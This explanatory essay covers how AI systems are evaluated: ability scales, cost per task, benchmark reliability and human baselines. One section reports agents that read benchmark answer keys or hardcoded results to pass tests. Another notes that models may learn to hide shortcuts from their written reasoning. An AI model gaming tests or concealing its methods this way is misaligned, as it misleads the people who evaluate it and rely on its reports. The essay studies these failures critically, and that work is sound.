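The system will probably fail, because the item needs level 4 logic and the system has level 2. Its extra science knowledge doesn't help. An easier logical step or more logical ability would probably change the outcome. With a logical ability of exactly 4, the system's chances on that scale would be about even, since ability is defined as the level at which a system succeeds 50% of the time.

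The same comparison can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's answers) scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Researchers cite all three as tests of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues put the model's quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, while hard OlymMATH items require level 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than hard OlymMATH but a lot of science knowledge. Opposite claims about whether a model "can reason" may therefore both be based on accurate scores.

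Many of the 20 benchmarks did not match their labels well. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also rated high on most of the other demand scales. Several tests of reasoning about time contained only easy items, so they could not separate good models from very good ones.

ADeLe also offers a way to reconcile its findings with those of Desai and colleagues. In the 15 models Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning models did markedly better on the reasoning scales. If that is right, reasoning and knowledge are distinct, and current benchmarks don't separate them because most items need some of each.

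### How well ADeLe predicts

For actual predictions, the researchers train a small statistical program on an item's 19 numbers and on a model's record of right and wrong answers. To judge it, they take one item that the model got right and one that it got wrong, and see how often the program gave the first a better chance of success. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and perfect foresight 1. A model's average score alone achieves 0.5, because it gives every item the same chance. The preprint compares ADeLe with two rivals that work from the text of the question, and reports averages over the 15 models that give more weight to the stronger ones:

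| Prediction from | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe ties with the trained language model, though training it takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics card for the language model. ADeLe's advantage grows as the items become less familiar. This result is better evidence that ADeLe measures ability than a high correlation between benchmarks would be, because the predictions concern single items from tests not used in training. BenchPress can estimate that a model will get about 70% on a new test, but it can't predict which items the model will answer correctly.

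The last column also shows how much remains unexplained. On new benchmarks, the figure for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but the figure for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The leading models of late 2026 are all reasoning models, so o1's figure is probably the better guide to how well the method would work today.

The study's age is a serious limitation. The strongest of its 15 models was o1, from late 2024, and the weakest were Babbage and Davinci, which had not been trained to follow instructions. o1 already answered 84% of the items correctly. Zhou and colleagues concede that they had very few good items at level 5 or above, so the current set could hardly measure the ability of a model like GPT-6 Astra. They propose a second scale, from 5 to 10+, for the hardest items. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but people must keep writing harder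 items for the top levels, just as they must for ordinary benchmarks that models have saturated.

The scales also leave out images, robots and most of what agents do, and few items required any understanding of other people. Because ADeLe re-sorts existing benchmark questions, it can't make up for missing ones.

### Unequal preparation

ADeLe rates how unusual an item is in general. It doesn't record whether one developer trained its model on similar items while another didn't.

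In the 2024 paper *Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed to remedy this by training all models on the same practice material for a task before comparing them. Suppose model X scores 70% on a set of tax questions and model Y scores 60%. After both train on the same 5,000 practice questions, X scores 74% and Y scores 80%. X led at first because it had already practised more, so Y gained more from the training.

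Which result to use depends on the purpose. An accountant who wants to use a model tomorrow should choose X, because nobody will train Y first. A firm that plans to adapt a model to its own work should choose Y. For judging progress, the second comparison is usually fairer, because it is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns. However, it requires access to each model's parameters, or at least a training service from the developer, so outsiders can't apply it to every leading model. It also requires a separate training run for each model and task.

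Differences in how much models train on each kind of task may also explain part of what BenchPress finds. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their second factor separates long-document and programming tests from web research and competition maths. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues that relates this factor to how much a model trained on the kind of task being tested. A model's apparent strength in one area may therefore reflect what its developer chose to train it on.

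### Combining many rankings

Averaging over many tests can guard against a misleading one. If the tests disagree, though, the ranking can depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests out of five, and B beats A on the other two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a third model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tests that A won, and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average place worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

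If A had beaten B on all five tests, adding another model could not have reversed their order. A varied set of tests covers more of what people use AI for, but its tests are also more likely to disagree about which model is better, which makes such reversals possible. The same problem occurs in elections, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can avoid it while meeting a few other basic conditions. Averaging scores instead of ranks prevents C from affecting the order of A and B. But a test whose scores range over 60 points then has far more influence on the order than one whose scores range over five. Rescaling the scores can correct this, but the choice of rescaling can also change the order.

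Variety does make a ranking more dependable in another respect. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks for agents. They separated the differences between models that persist across benchmarks from advantages that appear on only one. In simplified form:

reliability = *G* / (*G* + *S*/*n* + other noise)

Here *G* is the variance of the lasting differences, *S* the variance of the advantages specific to one benchmark, and *n* the number of benchmarks. If *G* and *S* were equal and there were no other noise, reliability would be 0.5 with one benchmark and 0.9 with nine. With the noise in the real data, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. An organiser who wants to know which models are generally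 strong should therefore prefer a variety of benchmarks, and remember that the order of closely matched models depends partly on the averaging rule.

Much of the remaining noise comes from the harness, which also shifted scores on ARC-AGI-3. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness were very reliable, at 0.94 or more on every benchmark. Rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, because changing the harness could change which model came out ahead. Hardy and colleagues calculate that, with the harnesses available, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by no more than about 0.10.

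## What a score cost and how it was reached

Changing the harness can change what a model costs to run as well as its rank. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, such as filtering a shop's products. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, but their scores were two percentage points apart. Anyone who saw only the scores would not know about the difference in cost, or whether either agent had done the tasks properly or found a way round them.

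### What goes into a system

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2018) list eight resources that an AI system may use: data, knowledge that people build in, software, hardware, human help (which they call manipulation), computation, network facilities and time. The boundaries between them are fuzzy. For example, a letter labelled by a clerk involves both data and human help.

They then express a system's value to a user as benefit minus costs:

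U = B(ψ) − Σ C*ₓ*(r*ₓ*)

Here ψ is the system's performance and B(ψ) is what that performance is worth to the user. For each resource *x*, r*ₓ* is the amount used and C*ₓ*(r*ₓ*) is its cost. The formula assumes that benefit and costs are separate and can be added up, which works best when both are in dollars. B and C differ from user to user, so the same system can be worth its cost to a bank but not to a student.

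The cost of an AI system includes one-time development and expenses that recur with use. Early speech recognition programs needed hours of adjustment for each new user, while later ones worked for nearly everyone straight away. Later programs may cost more to develop but still be cheaper overall, because their makers can spread the development cost over millions of users. A benchmark that records only accuracy does not measure this advantage.

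An AI system may also burden people other than those who run it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres, which save companies wages but leave customers to struggle through menus.

### Four letter sorters

Suppose the mail-order firm can choose between four programs for sorting its letters. The last three columns give the net benefit per 1,000 letters if each correct label is worth 10 cents, $1 or $5 to the firm.

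| Sorter | Correct per 1,000 | Cost per 1,000 | At 10 cents | At $1 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | $5 | **$85** | $895 | $4,495 |
| B | 950 | $20 | $75 | **$930** | $4,730 |
| C | 940 | $40 | $54 | $900 | $4,660 |
| D | 970 | $80 | $17 | $890 | **$4,770** |

D is the most accurate, but it is the worst choice if a correct label is worth 10 cents or $1. It gets 20 more letters right than B for an extra $60, so it is a better choice than B only if a correct label is worth more than $3. If a correct label is worth less than 30 cents, A is the best choice.

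C is never the best choice, because B is both cheaper and more accurate. The other three systems make up the Pareto front, which means that any system that beats one of them on cost or accuracy is worse on the other. Drawing the front lets every firm rule out C without knowing what a correct label is worth. Each firm still has to choose among the other three.

Suppose somebody builds a fifth sorter that gets 950 letters right for $2. It would tie with B for second on the leaderboard and probably attract little attention. But it would push both A and B off the front, and every firm using either could save money without losing accuracy. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count this as progress. They also see value in a method that falls slightly short of the front if it is very different from the leading ones, since researchers may need it when the usual approach stops improving.

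A firm can also combine systems. If it sends half its letters to B and half to D, it gets 960 right for $50. Kapoor and colleagues therefore join the points on their front with straight lines, and drop any system that a mixture of two others would beat. This makes sense when the only cost is a fee per task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that a firm mixing two systems has to set up both, so it incurs any one-off costs of each.

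### AlphaZero and the choice of what to count

DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Fan, AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master all learned partly from human games. The first two were named after the professionals they played, Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. AlphaZero used a similar approach to master chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go.

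Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared the five programs on playing strength, computation and human help. They converted computation on different processors into a common unit, and measured human help by the rating of the players whose games a program had learned from. Only AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero were on the front. AlphaGo Fan was not, because AlphaGo Zero played better, used less computation and needed no human games. AlphaZero was not on the front either, but they still call it a breakthrough because it could learn several games, while the others could learn only one.

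The front did not capture this because generality was not one of its dimensions. If we add the number of games a program can learn, AlphaZero joins the front. But with enough dimensions, almost every system is the best at something, so the front excludes almost none of them. We therefore have to choose which dimensions matter, and reasonable people will disagree about that, just as they disagree about which benchmarks to include in an average.

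The comparison was also incomplete. DeepMind's papers reported performance and data fairly well but gave no hardware costs for any of the five programs, and AlphaZero's strength at Go could only be partly estimated. Working out costs afterward depends on what developers chose to publish.

### Scores at different levels of spending

A learning curve shows a system's performance against the amount of practice it has had, and a final score is one point on that curve. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found learning curves in many papers on a collection of Atari video games.

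Two game-playing programs could both reach 1,000 points after 10,000 practice games, even if one had 900 points after 500 games and the other took 9,000 games to get that far. Their final scores would be the same, but only the first would be useful to someone training a robot that can make perhaps 500 attempts before its parts wear out. Plotting each program's score against the number of games played would show this difference, and also whether either program was still improving when practice stopped. The faster learner would also do better by Chollet's measure of intelligence, provided it didn't start with more built-in knowledge.

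A language model's score also depends on how much it reasons before it answers, which users can often choose. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested this for version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. This 23-point difference between two settings of the same model is larger than most differences between rival models at the top of the table. A launch announcement that gives only the higher score leaves out how well the model performs at the cheaper settings users may choose.

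Raising a model's reasoning effort doesn't always improve its score. Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave an equal or lower score in 21 of them. Their models date from 2025, but the problem persists. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's model scored 33.4% on the benchmark GDP.pdf at its second-highest effort setting and 28.0% at its highest.

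### Rankings that change with cost

Cost figures are easier to find now than they were in 2018. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) plotted accuracy against cost for agents on 164 programming problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) added per-task metrics to its index in June. It calculates cost per task by multiplying the tokens (short pieces of text) that a model reads and writes by the developer's prices, dividing by the number of tasks, and weighting each benchmark as the index does.

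In October 2026, the three leading models were close in score but not in cost:

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest score, but at about $1.30 per task GPT-6.1 Sol was 20 points ahead, unless Opus has a setting between low and maximum that does much better for a few cents more. At full effort, Opus cost $8.77 more per task and scored three or four points higher, depending on rounding. If each point meant one more success in 100 tasks, each extra success would cost roughly $220 to $290. This is only an indication of scale, because the index combines nine benchmarks with different scoring rules and isn't really a success rate. An extra success is worth that much in some legal or scientific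 work, but not in most letter sorting.

Cost can decide the choice between models with similar programming scores. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, while Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58. That one-point difference is no basis for choosing between them, but the average task cost $6.86 with Neon, $12.61 with Opus and $15.47 with Fable.

The model with the highest score can be on the front and still be the worst value for most people. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave that model the highest score, 65, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. It was the most expensive of 73 models, but it was on the front because no other model scored as high at any price. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, the most expensive run usually did not get the best result. It was on the front in only one of their nine benchmarks, whereas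 the very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven.

### Progress that shows up as a lower price

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026. By mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task, or about 94 cents based on Astra's cost in October. A chart of the highest score to date would not show this, since several models already scored more than 57. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* makes such changes visible by charting how the cost of reaching fixed levels of ability changes over time.

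A model can get worse at some tasks even when its overall score stays the same. GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the index of coding agents, largely because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Somebody who uses the model mainly to answer such questions may have gained nothing from the upgrade.

Prices are also an imperfect guide to the resources a model uses, because a company can change them at any time. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model tied with GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the index and cost $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. But that price included a 50% launch discount, and at the full price of $3.98, Argon cost more than Astra. It also wrote more than twice as many tokens per task, 62,000 compared with 27,000.

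The opposite happened when Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's leading model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra used fewer tokens for a similar score on the general index, but OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so the score cost more to reach. The change therefore looks like progress if measured in tokens but a step back if measured in dollars. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar disagreement with Claude Opus 4.1, which was on the front in three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens and in one when they counted dollars.

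Discounts and price wars don't affect token counts, but the counts don't reflect that a large model needs more computation per token than a small one. Neither figure covers everything on the 2018 list. A price per task may include part of the cost of training, or it may be less than the company spends on running the model, and outsiders can't tell which. The price also leaves out the time people spend writing instructions and checking results.

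Defenders of plain scores have a good answer to much of this, which is that prices fall quickly. If the price of a given score can drop by 85% in eleven weeks, today's expensive record is a preview of what many people will be able to afford next year. The highest score at any price is the right number for someone who wants to know what AI can do at all, but cost matters far more to someone choosing what to use this month or predicting how widely businesses will adopt a system. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies already compete more on cost, reliability and usefulness because the performance gap between the top models has shrunk.

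### Passing without doing the work

Most benchmarks grade only outcomes, which in an extreme case can give credit to a program that does nothing. Suppose the mail-order firm tests customer-service programs on 100 refund requests, then checks whether its accounts are as they should be. Thirty requests break the firm's refund policy, so no money should move. A program that does nothing gets those 30 right and scores 30%. Because it also costs nothing to run, it is on the Pareto front.

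The firm could find this flaw in a minute by running the do-nothing program first. It could then require each program it tests to tell the customer why there is no refund, or report how far each score exceeds 30%. Test makers who skip this check may credit a weak system with skill it doesn't have.

Real agents find subtler ways to pass. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 records of agents working on three benchmarks, then read a sample of the flagged cases to check how many had been flagged correctly. In eight cases, an agent on AssistantBench, which tests web research, had found the answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents had written plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. These agents may not have broken any rule they were given, but their methods would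 be useless on a question nobody had answered before.

Records of a model's work can also expose human mistakes in the evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness from the official code of TAU-bench, a customer-service test, included actual benchmark items among its worked examples, which the scores alone had not revealed. They threw out the results they had already paid for.

Outcome grading also gives very different failures the same score. On a typical web benchmark, an agent that admits it can't complete a booking gets zero, and so does one that posts the customer's credit card number online. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore pose very different risks. A test maker can partly fix this by subtracting points for harmful mistakes, which doesn't require judging the agent's method.

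Scores can be too low for similar reasons. AssistantBench's instructions are not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found enough information to answer correctly but didn't answer because it wasn't sure. In about 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those failures reflect problems with the test more than the agent's ability.

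### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence on how far passing a test can differ from doing good work comes from programming, because software projects have people whose job is to accept or reject changes. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have studied this difference twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an AI agent on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. METR judged one attempt per task by whether the project could accept it without substantial extra work. The agent's code often worked but could not be used as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. The study was small, and its reviewers were not maintainers of either project.

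The second study, by METR (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source software. The model writes a patch, or set of code changes, and automated tests determine whether it succeeded. METR hired four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without knowing who or what had written each one.

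Human reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a 34% approval rate becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for their inconsistency.

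Some patches were rejected over style or the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults, such as breaking other code or not fixing the problem. The mix of reasons varied between models, and the scores did not reflect this. Claude 4 Opus won only slightly more approvals than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude 4 Opus on 60, yet GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

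The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage. Each had a single attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments from the maintainers and tries again. The human patches had already been through that process, and a reviewer may have recognised some of them. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which removed one common reason for rejecting the models' patches. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

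METR's study is strong evidence that the scores overstated how much of the models' code was ready to use, but weak evidence that they exaggerated how fast the models improved. Scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted approval rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than scores. METR suggests the gap between scores and approval rates may help explain why developers in its 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

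Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than any valid solution. METR found this problem in one of the 27 problems it checked. That is reassuring for SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened for such tests, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be a few times higher.

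OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of growing contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Newer tests are designed to measure what maintainers care about. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 private tasks and grades each patch on whether a maintainer would merge it. A patch that fails any essential check gets zero. Artificial Analysis included the test in its October index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, and three models tied for second place at 42%. These scores leave much more room for improvement than the near-perfect scores on older tests, but a four-point lead on 132 tasks is weak evidence of a real difference between models.

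### The same task, several times

A single run can also hide whether a system succeeds reliably. Take two letter sorters that are each 80% accurate. Steady always gets the same 800 letters in 1,000 right and the same 200 wrong. Erratic has an 80% chance of getting any letter right, each time it tries. If both sort the same letters five times, their average scores will be almost identical, but other figures will differ:

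| Measure over five runs | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Letters right every time | 80% | 33% |
| Letters right at least once | 80% | 99.97% |
| Letters right in at least three runs | 80% | 94% |

The second row comes from raising 0.8 to the fifth power. Researchers call this measure pass^5 and the one in the third row pass@5. Erratic will look almost perfect if a developer reports pass@5, but poor if the developer reports pass^5.

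Neither sorter is better in every way. With Steady, the firm can learn which kinds of letters it gets wrong and give those to a clerk. With Erratic, the firm can run every letter five times and take the most common answer, which will be right for at least 94% of letters but costs five times as much. That method doesn't work for actions that are hard to undo. For example, an agent that books the right flight four times out of five can't use it, because each attempt would make another booking.

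Test organisers increasingly repeat their runs. *AI Agents That Matter* reported the average, lowest and highest accuracy and cost over five runs of each agent. Artificial Analysis runs every FrontierCode task three times. Some older headline figures were generous, such as the share of FrontierMath problems that any model had ever solved.

Some evidence suggests that leading models can be very consistent on hard material. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. At launch, seven leading models each solved the same 30 questions in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis dropped those 30 from its index because they no longer separated the models. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it also gets the 30 easier ones right, its score on the full set would be about 84%. The 72% figure is better for comparing models, but it leaves out the 30 questions that leading models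 almost always get right.

Repeating a run in the same harness tests only one kind of reliability. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the harness can alter which tasks a model solves even when its total score stays the same. A company that has tested a model on its most important tasks may therefore need to repeat those tests after changing the software around the model.

### When the result is enough

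Many users care only about results. Someone who needs a bridge design checked wants to know whether the bridge will stand, and a correct answer reached by an odd route is still correct. On this view, the trouble with SWE-bench Verified was that it measured too few results, not that it ignored how the models worked. Maintainers also want readable code that fits the rest of the project, which the automated tests did not measure. Better outcome tests can fix that problem, as FrontierCode tries to do.

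This reply holds for much of the evidence, including the do-nothing program and the wrong credit card. It doesn't cover an agent that looks up the answer key. That agent gives exactly the answer the user asked for, but its method matters because it will fail on the next question. A test maker can sometimes catch this without looking at the method, by asking new questions with no published answers, but those are costly to keep producing.

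Judging the process is also expensive and uncertain. METR had to recruit and pay maintainers to review 296 patches, whereas automated tests can grade thousands for very little. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. People who grade a method may mark down a valid one because it is unfamiliar, which would penalise the originality that critics say benchmarks fail to reward. Using a language model to inspect the records is cheaper, but someone has to check its judgements.

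The case for grading outcomes alone is clearest in mathematics, because a computer can check proofs. The system writes every step in a formal language, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the ones before it. If the proof passes, it is correct, whether the model found it through insight or after a million failed attempts. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem would also pass. They may also want a proof they can learn from, which the check doesn't guarantee. Few other fields have a check like this, and no program can verify a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis line by line.

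Where no such check exists, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers is not a reliable substitute, because the model can take a shortcut that does not appear there. If developers penalise the shortcuts that the reasoning reveals, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning while still taking them. A grader who relied on the written reasoning would then see an improvement that had not happened. Records of what an agent did, such as the files it opened and the pages it visited, are harder to fake in this way. Kapoor and colleagues used such records to discover that agents had read the answer key.

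## Comparisons with human performance

A benchmark score of 92% means little without a point of comparison. The usual comparison is with people, so developers and journalists describe systems as "human-level" or "superhuman". The comparison may be with an average adult, a trained specialist or a team of the best specialists, and whether the label fits often depends on which of these is used.

### Who sat the test

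Suppose the mail-order firm's latest sorter gets 92% of the 200 test letters right, and the firm then gives the same letters to people:

| Who sorted the letters | Score | The sorter's 92% is |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public with no training | 85% | above human level |
| Experienced clerks, on average | 94% | below human level |
| Three clerks who vote on each letter | 99% | far below human level |

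If each clerk is right 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three are right on 0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 = 99% of the letters. Voting would help less if the clerks tended to make mistakes on the same letters. Two newspapers could truthfully report opposite conclusions about whether the sorter has passed human level.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts human performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at about 70% for experts in the relevant field. Leading models now score above 92%. But the human figure describes a panel of specialists, and a single chemist who also had to answer the physics questions would probably score below 70%.

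Many human baselines are also badly made. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that researchers often test few people, recruit whoever is easiest to find, give people and models different items, and don't report how uncertain the human score is.

Even a comparison with no other flaws can be unreliable if it tests too few people. Barton's accounting test included 12 junior accountants. If we assume that accountants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of 12 people has a standard error of 12/√12, or about 3.5 points. A model would then need a lead of about seven points before we could say with much confidence that it beats the typical junior accountant.

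### The same questions under different conditions

People's scores also depend on how they take the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduce benchmarks of visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

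To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues gave people 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. They cut each question to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, too short a time to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the image.

| Viewing time | Question shown | Human accuracy |
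|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | after the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | after the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | before the image | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues tested 20 models. Thirteen beat people who had only a glimpse and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Many of the 20 are small or old, so the count is weak evidence about the best current systems, but it shows that an unreported detail of the human test can change whether a model appears to beat people. They recommend unlimited viewing with the question first, since this best matches how researchers test models.

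Even that condition doesn't show the most that people can do. On V\*, a test of high-resolution detail, participants scored 60.6%, while the benchmark's paper reports 98.95% for people. The two figures come from different sets of items and answer formats, but the gap is most likely because participants couldn't zoom in. The pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide, so some details may have been too small to see. A model that outscores people under those conditions may do so only because it could see the images in more detail.

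Fuller reporting would let readers spot such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, and what qualifications and resources they had. It also asks developers to say how the human test differed from the model's, or to explain why they have no human baseline.

### A scale for the whole population

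A good human baseline is expensive, and it becomes useless when a harder benchmark replaces the one it was made for. Romero and colleagues propose comparing AI with humans by ability instead, so that the comparison carries over from one benchmark to the next. Software researchers already do something similar when they rate tasks by how long a person takes to finish them.

On the proposed scales, an item's level depends on how many people in the world could answer it:

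L = −log*ᴮ*(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, an item that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The calibration works like this:

1. Romero and colleagues collect text-only items with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS.
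2. A language model rates how much of each ability an item demands, on the ADeLe scales.
3. Language models estimate what share of the world would answer the item correctly. They get the item, the success rate of the people who took it, and descriptions of those people and of the world's population.
4. The researchers turn each estimated share into a difficulty with a base-10 logarithm.
5. For each ability, they take the items on which no other demand is higher and fit a line through the average difficulty at each rated level. If the slope of the line is *m*, the base for that ability is 10*ᵐ*.

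Suppose 60% of the 15-year-olds who took PISA solved a maths problem. A language model might adjust that to an estimate of 30% for the world population, because many adults have forgotten their school maths and others had little schooling. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the problem's difficulty is −log₁₀(0.3), or about 0.5. If this measure of difficulty rises by 0.7 with each level of some rating scale, that scale's base is 10^0.7, or about 5, so each level up cuts the share of people who succeed to about a fifth.

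The bases differed greatly. Romero and colleagues found about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for "volume" (how long an item takes). By those figures, about one person in 680 could answer a level 4 knowledge item, but only one in a million could answer a level 4 volume item. A model that scored 4 on both would be much further ahead of people on volume. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so items rated as more demanding were barely harder for people. On the scale for understanding other people, the higher-rated items were even easier, probably because there were too few of them.

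The results depend on the language models' estimates, and the evidence that these are accurate is mixed. Romero and colleagues tested the models by giving them the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking for the rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a collection of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, whereas reusing the subgroup's rate would have been off by about 7. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own rates had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse on that test.

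Estimating for the whole world is harder still, and the estimates can't be checked because nobody has given these items to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues also found larger errors for cultures further from those that dominate the models' training text. They define "human-level" clearly, but their measurements are too unreliable to settle whether a particular model has reached it.

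### Does the yardstick have to be human?

Romero and colleagues compare their unit to horsepower, which lets an engineer rate a mill or a light bulb without implying that either should resemble a horse. Others have tried to leave people out of the definition altogether. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the "universal intelligence" of a system π as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

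The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the system's expected reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Like an ordinary benchmark score, this is a weighted sum of results, but the weights depend on how simple each environment is instead of on a benchmark maker's choices. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

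As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate this sum for a real system. A program's length also depends on the programming language, so the choice of language affects which environments count most.

Hernández-Orallo's "universal psychometrics" has a similar aim but is meant for actual testing. He wants to give people, animals and machines the same tests, and to derive an item's difficulty from the item itself, for example by how much computation its simplest solution needs. In 2011 he and his colleagues gave an early test of this kind to people and to Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and the two scored about the same. The test must have failed to measure something, since Q-learning is plainly less intelligent than a person, though this difference is plain to us only because we already have a human idea of what intelligence looks like.

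In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that no system, humans included, can be good at every possible task. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. A test of general intelligence must therefore cover a limited range of tasks, and Chollet holds that the human range is the only one in which we could recognise general intelligence.

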